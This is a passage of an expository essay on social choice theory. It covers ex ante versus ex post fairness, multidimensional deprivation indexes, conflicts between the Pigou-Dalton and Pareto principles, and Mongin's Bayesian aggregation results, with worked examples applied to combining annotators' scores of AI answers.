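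The orders diverge further when values are worth more together than apart. Suppose each grant is useless without the other, so the group multiplies the two values. If it combines values first, "Winner takes both" is worth 0.5 to each person and "Swap" is worth 0. If it averages over chance first, each person gets 0.5 on each value under both options, so both options are worth 0.25. Here the group should combine values first, because a person benefits only if they get both grants in the same outcome.

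A group could return to an ordinary table by making one column for each pair of a value and a state. In their earlier paper on tables, Mongin and Pivato warn that this is sometimes a mistake, because the group then does some of the aggregation when it defines the table, before any axiom applies.

### Harsanyi's defense

Harsanyi replied to critics like Diamond in 1975 that a group deciding for others should meet the same standards of rationality as anyone else, including the sure-thing principle. Only one state will happen, so if the coin lands heads, a prize Ben would have won on tails does him no good. Amartya Sen answered that this begs the question, because Diamond's example is a test of whether those standards are right.

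Harsanyi also argued that "Fixed" looks unfair only because we ignore an earlier lottery. Before anyone knew who would be Ann and who would be Ben, each had an even chance of the lucky position. Harsanyi called this the "great lottery of life", as Mongin and Pivato report. If we count it, "Fixed" offers the same chances as "Apart". But this defense would excuse almost any favoritism, since everyone could have been born as the favorite. Simon Grant and colleagues also deny that a lottery over identities has to obey the same axioms as a lottery over outcomes. A group can reasonably think that a real coin toss gives Ben something that an imaginary one doesn't.

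Fleurbaey's more careful argument starts with a device that already has the winner's name on it. If we can read the name and it is Ann's, the situation is the same as "Fixed". If it is Ben's, an impartial group finds the situation equally good. Hiding the name should then make no difference. A coin toss is like a device with a hidden name, because its initial conditions already determine the winner. An observer who knew everything would see one winner and one loser in either case, and a group that knows everything except the name should judge as that observer would.

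The weak point is the step that hides the name, because it depends on the assumption that a group that is indifferent whichever name it reads must also be indifferent when it can't read the name. This is the separability of states that Diamond rejects. Fleurbaey also grants that "Fixed" would be worse if Ann won because she was, say, the niece of the king's butler, so he adds that an earlier coin toss had selected her. Diamond could accept the conclusion with that addition, because Ben would then have had his chance.

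### Tossing the coin again

The economist Peter Hammond raised another objection, about consistency over time. Suppose the group tosses the coin and Ann wins. The group can now give her the good or toss again, which is the same choice between "Fixed" and "Apart" that it faced before. If a toss was fairer then, it seems fairer now and after every later toss, so the group never hands over the good.

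Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal replied that a group's decisions can depend on the past. Once Ben has had a fair chance, he has no claim to another. This view requires rejecting Hammond's axiom that only future possibilities matter. That seems a small loss, since promises and debts also make the past matter.

Epstein and Segal also proposed replacing Harsanyi's sum with a quadratic formula in people's expected utilities. A simple example adds the product of the expected utilities to their sum, which gives 1 + 0 = 1 for "Fixed" and 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 for "Apart". The formula satisfies the Pareto principle, but it also gives "Together" 1.25, so it doesn't help with Broome's case.

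### Making unfairness part of the outcome

Broome's response was to redescribe the outcomes. Losing a fair toss and losing without having had a chance are different outcomes for Ben, so they shouldn't both count as 0. According to *Treating Broome Fairly*, the basic principle of Broome's theory of fairness is to treat equal claims equally.

Suppose a person's utility falls by 0.2 if they lose while someone with an equal claim wins, and by another 0.2 if they had no chance of winning. "Fixed" then has a total of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 in each state, and "Apart" has 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. "Together" has no unfairness and still averages 1. Harsanyi's sum now gives the ranking that many people want, without violating expected utility theory or the Pareto principle.

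This method makes fairness another value, with its own scores in the three-dimensional table, but those scores can't vary freely. To fill in Ben's fairness score for tails, we have to know what he would have received on heads. Ben can't lose in both states and also have had a chance, so some combinations of scores are impossible, whereas the theorems about additive rules normally assume that cells can vary independently. The group also still has to compare chances, but it now does so when it scores the outcomes instead of when it combines them.

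Fleurbaey points out that if a group can add an outcome's history to its description whenever an axiom causes trouble, the axiom no longer rules anything out. The group therefore needs an independent account of which differences between outcomes matter. Broome's theory of claims is meant to provide one, but Eyal, in *Against Fair Chances*, argues against both Diamond and Broome that fairness doesn't apply directly to people's prospects. On that view, the extra 0.2 for having had no chance should be zero.

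If Ann and Ben don't care about unfairness, the Pareto principle holds only for their utilities as corrected by the group, and the group may still overrule what they actually want. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2010), in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, complain that Hammond and Broome never worked out how far the corrected utilities would differ from people's own preferences.

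### Equality after the fact

Fleurbaey keeps the original utilities and uses the ex post order. For each state, he finds the level of utility that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as the actual distribution. He then averages these levels over the states. The ex post column in the earlier table is an example. The method satisfies the Pareto principle when nobody faces any risk, and also when everyone is sure to share the same fate, as in "Together".

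In other cases it may overrule everyone, as with "Wide" and "Narrow". Fleurbaey defends this by arguing that the group knows something its members don't. Ann and Ben each hope to get 81, but the group knows that one of them will end up with 9. They agree only because neither knows who will lose, and the group can side with that person, whoever it is.

But the method has another cost, because people whom a decision doesn't affect can change its result. Suppose Ann can have 36 for certain or an even chance of 100 or 0, while a third person, Cal, gets the same amount either way. The group again uses a power mean with exponent 1/2 within each state:

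| | Ann takes 36 | Ann takes the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Cal has 0 | 9 | 12.5 |
| Cal has 100 | 64 | 62.5 |

Ann prefers the gamble, which has an expected utility of 50. The group lets her take it if Cal has nothing but not if he has 100, because losing would then leave her far behind him. This would be so even if Cal had died centuries ago. A group could refuse to count the dead, but then its judgments might change whenever somebody dies.

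Fleurbaey and colleagues conclude that a group that cares about equality faces three evils, which they call irrationality, paternalism and non-separability. They ask whether the group could escape by also considering what might have happened instead when it evaluates an outcome. One of their formulas mixes the utility a person gets with the utility they could expect beforehand. With equal parts of each, the winner in "Apart" has 0.75 and the loser 0.25. Using the same power mean, "Fixed" gets 0.25, "Apart" gets 0.47 and "Together" gets 0.5, which matches both Diamond's and Broome's preferences.

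The formula still lets unaffected people change the result. Fleurbaey and colleagues prove that a group can't care about unequal outcomes if it prevents unaffected people from changing the result, meets their conditions of rationality and impartiality, and follows people's own view of a risk whenever everyone shares the same fate. It can care about unequal chances. But if it does, in the standard case where a prospect's value is linear in its possible results, it has to judge people's lives afterwards by their prospects alone, as if "bad luck does not hurt".

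### Is Broome's case stronger?

Li and colleagues think it is, because two people can affect each other, while heads and tails can never both happen. A defender of Diamond can answer that fair chances don't require interaction between states. Before the toss, Ann and Ben each have a chance in the actual world, and it remains true afterwards that they had it, however the coin lands. The group is comparing what two people had, much as Broome does. Li and colleagues also think timing matters. They say ex ante fairness seems more natural if chance is resolved after the decision, and ex post fairness if it was resolved earlier but nobody knows the result.

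Broome's preference also depends on what is at stake. If the good is survival, "Apart" means one certain death, and "Together" means an even chance of two deaths or none. Fleurbaey cites Ralph Keeney's observation that many people want to avoid catastrophes, so they would choose "Apart", contrary to Broome's preference. Diamond's preference for sharing risks equally remains plausible in such cases.

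Keeney showed that these two attitudes conflict if a group maximizes expected utility and looks only at the number of deaths. Compare three options for Ann and Ben:

| | No deaths | One death | Two deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben dies for certain | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Each has a separate even risk | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Both share one even risk | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Each step down the table takes half the probability away from one death and splits it equally between no deaths and two. Expected utility is linear in probabilities, so both steps change it by the same amount. If the group prefers separate risks to Ben's certain death because separate risks are fairer, it must also prefer the shared risk to separate risks, even though the shared risk doubles the chance that both people die. In 1982 Broome himself used Diamond's argument to question whether expected utility is the right assumption for such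 cases.

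## Equality between people and equality within each value

Both orders cause problems for a group that cares about equality, even when chance plays no part. The value-first order gives the same result whether or not several losses fall on the same person. The person-first order can account for this, but if it uses people's own weights, it has to reject some transfers from a person who has more of everything to a person who has less. Economists found both problems while measuring poverty and living standards, where each cell records how one person is doing, so the arguments apply to personal-stake scores. They don't apply when Ann, as a judge, gives an answer low scores for both accuracy and clarity, because those scores aren't losses to her.

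### When losses pile up

Pattanaik and colleagues compare two societies of two people. A 1 means that the person is deprived in that attribute, and a 0 means that they aren't:

| | Stacked: value 1 | Stacked: value 2 | Spread: value 1 | Spread: value 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both societies have one deprived person per attribute, but many people would call "Stacked" worse. Pattanaik and colleagues examine this intuition before relying on it. Going from "Stacked" to "Spread" moves a deprivation from someone who has two to someone who has none, which helps the worse-off person. Whether it also reduces the total harm depends on how the attributes interact. Cold does more damage to a badly nourished person, so nourishment and shelter are substitutes, meaning that having more of one makes losing the other less harmful. Moving the exposure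 to the well-nourished person therefore also reduces the total harm. If the attributes are complements, the move still helps the worse-off person but increases the total harm.

Pattanaik and Xu (2021) say in *Measurement of individual and social well-being*, a draft book chapter, that they can't think of a plausible example of complements. But relevance and clarity, from the earlier examples, seem to be complements. A group might reasonably prefer one person getting a good answer over two people getting useless ones. So who bears the second loss can matter for complements as well as substitutes.

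### Why no value-first index can detect it

Each column of "Stacked" contains the same numbers as the matching column of "Spread", so a value-first index seems bound to rate the two societies equally. There is a possible loophole, though. The index could count person 1 more heavily in the column for value 2, which would distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1). Pattanaik and colleagues close this loophole in their Proposition 3, which says that no value-first procedure can meet all three of these conditions:

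- **Anonymity:** swapping two people's entire rows leaves the society's overall deprivation unchanged.
- **Non-invariance:** in at least one table, swapping two people's numbers on a single attribute changes the overall deprivation.
- **Positive responsiveness:** if the society's deprivation rises on at least one attribute and falls on none, its overall deprivation rises.

Non-invariance is a weak condition because it requires only one table in which a swap matters, whether the swap makes things better or worse.

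The proof is short for the two societies above. Suppose that a value-first index rates "Stacked" as worse.

1. The column for value 1 is the same in both societies, so the index gives it the same group score. The difference must come from value 2. By positive responsiveness, (1, 0) must have a higher deprivation score there than (0, 1).
2. Now make person 2 deprived in value 1 in both societies. The two group scores for value 1 may change, but they still equal each other, and the scores for value 2 stay as they were. The changed "Stacked" is therefore still worse than the changed "Spread".
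3. The changed "Stacked" has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), and the changed "Spread" has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). These are the same rows with the people swapped, so anonymity makes the two societies equally deprived. This contradicts step 2.

If the index rates "Spread" as worse, the same argument works with the names exchanged. With more attributes, the second step repeats until the two people differ only on the attribute they swapped.

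An earlier version of the paper, *On procedures for measuring deprivation and living standards of societies* (Pattanaik, Reddy and Xu, 2007), credits the philosopher Thomas Pogge with earlier examples of the difficulty. It also summarizes a related theorem from *On Measuring Deprivation and the Standard of Living in a Multidimensional Framework* (Dutta, Pattanaik and Xu, 2003) about when the two orders always agree. Dutta and colleagues call the necessary conditions "extremely stringent". If both orders use aggregation functions of a similar form and meet some mild requirements, they agree only when the group ranks societies by the plain sum of all the cells. Without those assumptions, the plain sum is not the only solution, because matching power means also agree.

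The plain sum is 2 for both "Stacked" and "Spread". Transforming the cells before adding them wouldn't distinguish the two, because an anonymous additive rule has to apply the same function to everyone's number in a column, up to a constant. Swapping two numbers within the column then leaves the total unchanged. So if a group chooses an additive rule to make the order irrelevant, and also wants anonymity, the total will be the same whether losses are stacked or spread, in either order.

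### Two United Nations indexes

The United Nations Development Programme published a value-first measure, the Human Poverty Index, from 1997 to 2009. For developing countries, the index started with rates such as the share of adults who couldn't read and the share of people not expected to reach 40. It then combined these rates using a power mean with exponent 3. The Multidimensional Poverty Index, which replaced it in 2010, first counts the deprivations in each household.

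The newer index uses two kinds of cutoff, as Alkire and Foster explain in *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (2016). One cutoff for each dimension determines whether a person is deprived in it. A further cutoff sets how widely deprived a person must be to count as poor. The index then adds up the deprivations of poor people only and divides the total by the largest number the whole population could have.

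*The framework*, a chapter of a book on poverty measurement by Alkire and colleagues, compares two societies with four people and four dimensions. In one, a single person has all four deprivations. In the other, each person has one, in a different dimension. The rate of deprivation is 25% in every dimension of both societies. Here is how several indexes rate them, with equal weights on the dimensions:

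| Index | One person has all four | Each person has one |
|---|---|---|
| Power mean of the four rates | 25% | 25% |
| Share of people with any deprivation | 25% | 100% |
| Counting index, one deprivation makes a person poor | 25% | 25% |
| Counting index, two deprivations make a person poor | 25% | 0% |

The third row shows that counting each person's deprivations first isn't enough to capture whether several fall on the same person. If one deprivation makes a person poor, the counting index is the average of all the cells, so the order of aggregation doesn't matter and the index doesn't reflect this stacking. The measure in the second row is also person-first, but its poverty score is four times as high for the society with spread-out deprivations as for the one with stacked deprivations.

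Only the stricter cutoff in the last row makes the first society look worse, but it gives no weight to someone with a single deprivation, however severe. Among people who meet the cutoff, the index just adds up deprivations, so two people with two and four deprivations count the same as two people with three each. Pattanaik and Xu (2018), in *On Measuring Multidimensional Deprivation*, criticize the book's methods both for identifying the deprived and for combining their deprivations.

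An index that squared each person's count before averaging would avoid these two problems. It would give 4 to the first society and 1 to the second, and it would rate two and four deprivations as worse than three and three. Pattanaik and colleagues urge countries to collect the linked data that such an index needs. In *Inequality of well-being* (2012), Decancq and Lugo stress the correlation between dimensions and also consider the person-first order more attractive.

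### Transfers that go in a circle

These person-first indexes count everyone's deprivations in the same way. Another difficulty appears when people weigh the values differently and the group wants to respect their weights.

Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, start from the Pigou-Dalton principle, a standard idea in the study of income inequality. Under this principle, moving income from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement, as long as the poorer person doesn't end up the richer of the two. With several goods, it may be unclear who is richer, so they use a very cautious version. It applies only if the giver has at least as much of every good as the receiver, both before and after the transfer, and starts with more of at least one.

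If everyone has the same tastes, a group can follow both this principle and the Pareto principle, for example by adding up everyone's utility using a suitable shared utility function. But if even two people have different tastes, no consistent ranking of all possible distributions can satisfy both principles.

To see why, suppose Ann counts a unit of health care as 2 and a unit of schooling as 1, while Ben counts them the other way around. Following Fleurbaey and Trannoy's construction, we need four distributions:

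| | Ann: care | Ann: schooling | Ben: care | Ben: schooling | Ann's overall score | Ben's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 20 | 4 | 25 | 12 | 44 | 49 |
| L | 22 | 8 | 23 | 8 | 52 | 39 |
| M | 16 | 21 | 8 | 16 | 53 | 40 |
| N | 12 | 19 | 12 | 18 | 43 | 48 |

The two principles rank them as follows:

- L is better than K, because Ben has more of both goods in K and gives Ann 2 units of care and 4 of schooling.
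- K is better than N, because both people prefer it.
- N is better than M, because Ann has more of both goods in M and gives Ben 4 units of care and 2 of schooling.
- M is better than L, because both people prefer it.

The ranking is circular. In each transfer, the giver mostly gives up the good they value more. Ben loses 10 points in the first transfer while Ann gains 8, and Ann loses 10 in the second while Ben gains 8. In terms of overall scores, the second transfer roughly undoes the first, yet both count as improvements under the principle.

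A group that adds Ann's and Ben's overall scores gets 93 for both K and M and 91 for both L and N, so it rejects both transfers. Another group might ignore personal weights and add the square roots of all four amounts. Its totals for K, L, M and N are 14.9, 15.1, 15.4 and 15.5. This group approves both transfers, but it also ranks N above K, even though Ann and Ben both prefer K.

The weights in this example are far apart, but Fleurbaey and Trannoy's proof works for any difference in tastes. It starts from a bundle of goods at which two people would trade one good for another at different rates, and it uses only bundles close to that one. A government considering a small reform could therefore face the same conflict.

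Giving one principle priority doesn't help either. Suppose the group uses the Pareto principle first and considers transfers only when people disagree. Ann and Ben disagree about K and L, and also about M and N, so the transfer principle decides both comparisons and the circle remains.

K and M divide different totals, so one could object that they aren't alternatives. This objection works for two people. If the total of each good is fixed and Ben has at least as much of everything as Ann, he has at least half of every good. He would never favor a change that left him with half or less of everything, so the two principles can't produce a circle. Fleurbaey and Trannoy show that with three or more people, the conflict can return even when the totals are fixed.

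They also prove a simpler conflict, between the Pareto principle and anonymity. In the earlier example, answer C swaps answer A's two rows, so anonymity makes the answers equally good, but Ann and Ben both prefer A. Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2016), in *Well-being Inequality and Preference Heterogeneity*, conclude more generally that a measure of inequality based on the table alone has to apply the same measure of well-being to everyone. Pattanaik and colleagues' impossibility result therefore doesn't rule out a value-first rule that uses personal weights, but such a rule violates anonymity as they define it.

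### Goods that people would trade away

A group could respect people's own trade-offs or insist on equality in particular goods. The economist James Tobin called the second position specific egalitarianism in 1970. Fleurbaey and Trannoy describe it as the view that some goods, such as health care, housing and education, should be available to people regardless of their income. They formalize it by applying the Pigou-Dalton principle to one good at a time, so transferring a good to someone who has less of it counts as an improvement even if the receiver has plenty of everything else. A specific egalitarian who applied this to every value would object to option P from the earlier comparison, in which each person had everything on one value and nothing on the other.

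Consider a good that someone wants to sell. Ann has $900 and Ben has $100, and each is entitled to five doctor's visits. Ben sells three of his visits to Ann for $150:

| | Before: money | Before: visits | After: money | After: visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 900 | 5 | 750 | 8 |
| Ben | 100 | 5 | 250 | 2 |

Ben and the buyer both prefer the result of the sale, so a person-first group that uses their own weights approves it. One reason to approve is that Ben knows better than the group whether he needs a checkup more than he needs to pay his rent. If the group forbids the sale, he keeps visits that he values less than the money and remains just as short of money. The sale also makes the distribution of money more equal.

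A specific egalitarian would point to the column for visits, which went from equal to very unequal. Ben may be selling only because he is poor, in which case his choice is weak evidence of how much health matters in his life. We could test this by asking whether he would still sell if he had as much money as Ann. If not, the problem is his poverty, and giving him money would solve it without a ban. If he would still sell, the specific egalitarian has to argue that equal access to care matters even when Ben has enough money to choose freely and disagrees. That is much harder to defend, though less so for something like a vaccine, which also protects other people.

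Fleurbaey and Trannoy discuss a case in which many people do reject the trade, the black market for kidneys in some developing countries. The market shows what poor sellers would accept and what rich buyers would pay, but Fleurbaey and Trannoy doubt we would want to use this information to judge welfare. They conclude that comparing bundles without considering tastes still has a role if tastes are unknown or if it would be wrong to rely on them.

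Judging each good separately doesn't explain what is wrong with selling kidneys. Suppose a poor person with two working kidneys sells one to a rich patient who has none. The distribution of kidneys goes from (2, 0) to (1, 1), and money moves from the richer person to the poorer one. Judged separately, both distributions improve. The objection that a transplant shouldn't depend on income concerns the relation between the two distributions, which the value-first order discards. That order can favor equal shares of a good, but when shares are unequal, it can't show whether the rich have more.

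### Repairing the transfer principle

Several economists have responded to the conflict by changing which transfers count as equalizing. *A consistent multidimensional Pigou-Dalton transfer principle* argues that we must first define who is worse off. It ranks bundles of goods by how the group ranks societies in which everyone has the same bundle. A transfer then counts as equalizing only if it goes from a person with a higher-ranked bundle to a person with a lower-ranked one.

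This ensures that the same person counts as worse off under the transfer principle and in the group's judgment. But the principle forces the ranking of bundles to be quasi-linear, which means that some goods, such as money, add to well-being at a constant rate and the others contribute a separate amount. An improvement in health would then be worth the same number of dollars to a poor person as to a rich one. The principle also uses a single ranking of bundles for everyone, so it doesn't help a group that wants to respect both Ann's and Ben's tastes.

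Decancq and colleagues take people's own tastes into account by measuring well-being as equivalent income. This is the income a person would find just as good as their actual situation if everything besides income were at its best level for them. An example from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) shows why a measure like this is useful. One person has an income of 50,000 and a health score of 70, and another has 40,000 and a score of 100, so neither is better off in both respects. If 100 means perfect health, the second person's equivalent income is 40,000. If the first would give up 15,000 for perfect health, their equivalent income is 35,000 and they are worse off than the second. If they would give up only 5,000, it is 45,000 and they are better off.

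Equivalent income satisfies the Pareto principle, so it must violate the original transfer principle. Suppose Ann has an income of 50,000 and a health score of 70, while Ben has an income of 40,000 and a health score of 60. If Ann would pay 25,000 for perfect health and Ben only 5,000, their equivalent incomes are 25,000 and 35,000. Ann then counts as worse off, although she has a higher income and better health. Decancq and colleagues accept this and keep a restricted transfer principle, under which income should move from a richer person to a poorer one when both already have the best level of everything else.

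Differences in taste can greatly affect such measures. Using survey data from Russia for 1995 to 2005, Decancq and colleagues estimated how much different groups cared about spending, health, housing and work. They found that differences in these preferences accounted for a considerable part of the inequality in equivalent incomes.

Fleurbaey and Trannoy's own proposal scores whole distributions instead of judging transfers one by one. It compares each actual distribution with imaginary ones that divide some multiple of a fixed bundle of resources. Each imaginary distribution must be efficient, and no person in it may have more of everything than another. The score is the largest multiple for which everyone finds the actual distribution at least as good as some imaginary one. This method satisfies the weak Pareto principle, but they admit that it loosens the connection between a distribution's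 score and its inequalities.

In a 2021 chapter, Pattanaik and Xu consider why it is hard to compare the well-being of people who have different values. Happiness is a mental state, so we can at least ask whether Ann gained more of it than Ben. But if well-being is the value a person places on their own life, they argue, no fact determines whether a rise of 0.5 on Ann's scale is bigger than a rise of 0.4 on Ben's. Someone has to make an ethical judgment about how much each scale counts, or apply one well-being function to everyone.

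For the rest of their book, Pattanaik and Xu choose a common function. Such a function could express values that everyone in the society shares, the result of a vote, or the researcher's own values, offered as a contribution to public debate. Pattanaik and Xu know of no social scientist who has claimed that his or her own function expresses shared values or the result of a vote.

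## Mongin's results: people who agree for opposite reasons

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities, but people also disagree about facts. Two people may then want the same thing because one expects it to turn out one way and the other expects the reverse. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin showed that a group generally can't respect every such agreement and also be consistent about risk. He also argued that the group has no duty to respect them.

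### The duel

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn. Each gives a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to calling off the duel, and −5 to losing, which is fatal. A gentleman with these utilities wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. Suppose each puts it at 0.9:

| | Probability that 1 wins | Probability that 2 wins | Utility if 1 wins | Utility if 2 wins | Expected utility of the duel |
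|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentleman 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | −5 | 0.4 |
| Gentleman 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | −2 | |

If the group calculates each man's expected utility and then averages them, the duel gets 0.4 and goes ahead. If it pools the probabilities and the utilities separately, the duel gets 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × (−2) = −2, and the group calls it off.

The gap of 2.4 is again a covariance, with probabilities in place of personal weights. It is positive because each man thinks the outcome he wants is the likely one. In the state where gentleman 1 wins, the probability he assigns to that state is 0.4 above the average and his utility is 3 above the average, while gentleman 2 is below both averages by the same amounts. The covariance in that state is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and the other state adds another 1.2.

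In Diamond's and Broome's examples, the ex ante and ex post orders disagreed only if the group cared about equality. Here they disagree even if the group just adds up utilities. Whoever wins, the total utility is 1 − 5 = −4, so the duel is worse than no duel in every state, yet beforehand both men prefer the duel.

### What Mongin proved

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, showed that the group cannot avoid the conflict with a cleverer procedure that forms its beliefs from its members' beliefs alone, forms its values from their values alone, and then maximizes expected utility. If the pooling of beliefs respects unanimity and the procedure always gives a Pareto-optimal result, the group must take its beliefs from a dictator.

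Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, didn't assume that the group pools beliefs and values separately. He took one fixed set of individual preferences and asked whether any group ranking could fit them. Both the individuals and the group satisfy Leonard Savage's axioms, which let us infer a person's probabilities and utilities from their choices. The result depends on two kinds of diversity:

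- People's probabilities are linearly independent if nobody's probabilities are a weighted combination of the others'. For two people, this just means that they differ.
- People's utilities are affinely independent if nobody's utility function is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. For every person, there is then a pair of lotteries that only that person isn't indifferent between.

Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* restates the theorem in a framework where outcomes can be lotteries with known probabilities. The strong Pareto principle in the last column requires the group to be indifferent between two options if everyone is. It also requires the group to strictly prefer one option if someone strictly prefers it and nobody strictly prefers the other.

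| Independent | Weak Pareto principle | Strong Pareto principle |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | The group has one person's utilities | Possible only if everyone's utilities match or are exact opposites, up to scale |
| Utilities | The group has one person's probabilities | Possible only if everyone has the same probabilities |
| Both | The group copies one person entirely | Impossible |

Even a dictator can't satisfy the strong principle when both kinds of independence hold. If the group copies Ann, it will be indifferent whenever she is, even when Ben has a preference.

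The argument for two people builds on Harsanyi's theorem, which still makes the group's expected utility a weighted sum of theirs. Choose an outcome z and set everyone's utility for it to 0. Now consider an option that gives outcome x in state s and z in every other state. With weights a₁ and a₂, and with p and u for the group's probabilities and utilities:

p(s)u(x) = a₁p₁(s)u₁(x) + a₂p₂(s)u₂(x)

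Adding this up over all states gives u(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x), because everyone's probabilities sum to one. Substituting that for u(x) and rearranging, we get

a₁[p(s) − p₁(s)]u₁(x) + a₂[p(s) − p₂(s)]u₂(x) = 0

If the two utility functions are independent, this can hold for every outcome x only if both coefficients are zero. Anyone with a nonzero weight must therefore have the same probabilities as the group. If the two people have different probabilities, only one of them can have a nonzero weight.

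With more people, the independence conditions can fail, and Mongin notes that some groups then escape the impossibility. The covariance shows one way to do it. Suppose four people are betting on rain:

| | Probability of rain | Utility of prize X | Utility of prize Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 2 |
| Person 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Person 3 | 0.8 | 4 | 2 |
| Person 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 2 |
| Group | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

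On average, people who expect rain like prize X no more than people who don't, so the covariance is zero. A bet that pays X if it rains has expected utilities of 0.8, 0.2, 3.2 and 0.8. Their average is 1.25, which equals the group's expected utility of 0.5 × 2.5. The same holds for every other bet on these prizes, so the group satisfies even the strong Pareto principle without copying anyone. But this requires beliefs and tastes to be uncorrelated, and in the duel they are perfectly correlated.

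### Agreement without shared reasons

If a group can't satisfy both the Pareto principle and Savage's axioms, it has to give up something. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) argues against the Pareto principle directly, without assuming that groups must be rational in Savage's sense. He calls it spurious unanimity when people share a preference but not the reasons for it.

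In his example, a poor country with old crafts and traditional farming considers building a bridge to a neighbor that is modernizing fast. All the citizens want the bridge, but for different reasons. Some expect it to end the old way of life, which they would welcome. The rest value that way of life and expect the bridge only to bring a little convenience.

Mongin holds that someone deciding for the group needs a reason to build the bridge. A preference alone isn't a reason, because it may express only a taste or overlook some of the consequences. The reasons must therefore come from the citizens, but their reasons are opposed, and the Pareto principle gives no way to choose between them. So the citizens' agreement is no argument for the bridge, though the bridge may still be a good idea.

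Such cases are common in theory. If two people assign different probabilities to events and rank at least two outcomes in opposite order, Savage's axioms guarantee infinitely many cases of spurious unanimity between them.

Mongin extends the argument to cases where nobody is uncertain. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make poor people's lives more convenient. "Cynics" want only the first effect, because they fear that poor people who become better off will demand more political power. "Sentimentalists" want only the second. If each group counts the effect it likes as 3 and the other as −1, everyone gives the bridge a total of 2. Mongin thinks this agreement carries no weight either.

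This extension is less convincing. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, point out that people generally approve of trade based on different tastes, because tastes can't be wrong, but that if a trade is based on incompatible beliefs, somebody may be mistaken. No new fact would change the cynics' or the sentimentalists' minds, and adding up their numbers gives 2 in either order. We may still want to ignore the cynics' reason because it is a bad one, but then the problem is what they want, not that others want something different.

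### Ann and Ben, corrected and uncorrected

Ann scored answer A at 10 for helpfulness and 0 for caution, and Ben did the reverse. If these scores are judgments about the same facts, their agreement on A is like the agreement on the duel, because each thinks A has the quality they care about most. Suppose they trust each other equally and settle on 5 for each value. Ann then rates A at 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5, and so does Ben. Both still give B a 6, so both now prefer B. The value-first order also ranks B higher, which contradicts their original preference but matches the one they have after correcting their scores.

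Settling on 5 assumes the two people are equally reliable. Suppose A's true score on each value is either 10 or 0, and whoever cares more about a value is right about it with probability q. A's expected score on each value is then 10q, so both people should prefer A if q is above 0.6. A fairly small advantage in judging the value each cares more about would justify their original choice.

If the scores are personal stakes, they don't need correcting. A gave Ann the information she needed and exposed Ben to no risk, and learning about Ben's experience gives Ann no reason to revise her own score. Pooled scores of 5 and 5 wouldn't match either person's experience, and choosing B on that basis would leave each of them 3 points worse off. Mongin's argument about the cynics doesn't apply, because neither person counts against A what the other counts in its favor, so a group can accept both reasons.

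### Is "respectful" a judgment or a stake?

Many values that annotators score combine the two. Suppose an answer explains a religious custom, and Ann gives it 8 for respect while Ben gives it 2. Ben's score may depend partly on a factual belief, for example that a word in the answer is a slur. It may also reflect how the answer made him feel, which isn't an error even if Ann felt differently.

A developer could separate these parts by giving each person the other's information and asking again. Say Ben learns that the word is the religious community's own name for the custom, and he raises his score to 5. Half of the original six-point difference was then a factual disagreement, and the other half may be personal. If Ann's weight on respect is 0.3 and Ben's is 0.7, this value contributes the following to the group's total:

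| Scores | Order | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Original (8 and 2) | person-first | 1.9 |
| Original (8 and 2) | value-first | 2.5 |
| Corrected (8 and 5) | person-first | 2.95 |

Neither order produces 2.95 from the original scores. Part of the covariance between weights and scores comes from personal differences, and the rest comes from mistakes. The person-first order keeps both parts and the value-first order drops both, but the group wants to keep only the part from personal differences.

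Even after this test, the remaining three points could come from a factual disagreement that nobody thought to ask about. And if Ben belongs to the community and Ann doesn't, his reaction is also evidence of how other members would react, so averaging it with Ann's guess would dilute the better evidence.

Weights can reflect factual beliefs too. In his paper on the Bayesian experts, Mongin observes that we think a hole in the ozone layer is bad because of scientific findings about it, and that a fortune is worth less to someone who knows he will die tomorrow. Similarly, Ann may put only a tenth of her weight on caution because she believes that careless answers rarely hurt anyone. If she is wrong about that, we would have to correct her weight on caution, not just her scores.

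### Limiting the Pareto principle to shared beliefs

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler respond to Mongin's theorem by restricting the Pareto principle to cases where everyone agrees on the probabilities of all the outcomes that the two options could produce. The two men disagree about these probabilities, so the group is free to reject the duel. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler deny only that the men's agreement justifies the duel, and they stress that they aren't arguing against the duel itself.

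They prove that a group satisfies the restricted principle exactly when its utilities are a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of its members' probabilities. The result about probabilities is surprising, since the principle concerns only cases where people already agree. If everyone gives an event a probability of one half, they are all indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning it if it doesn't. The group must then be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a probability of one half. With a rich enough set of events, this constraint forces the group's probabilities to be linear in its members' probabilities.

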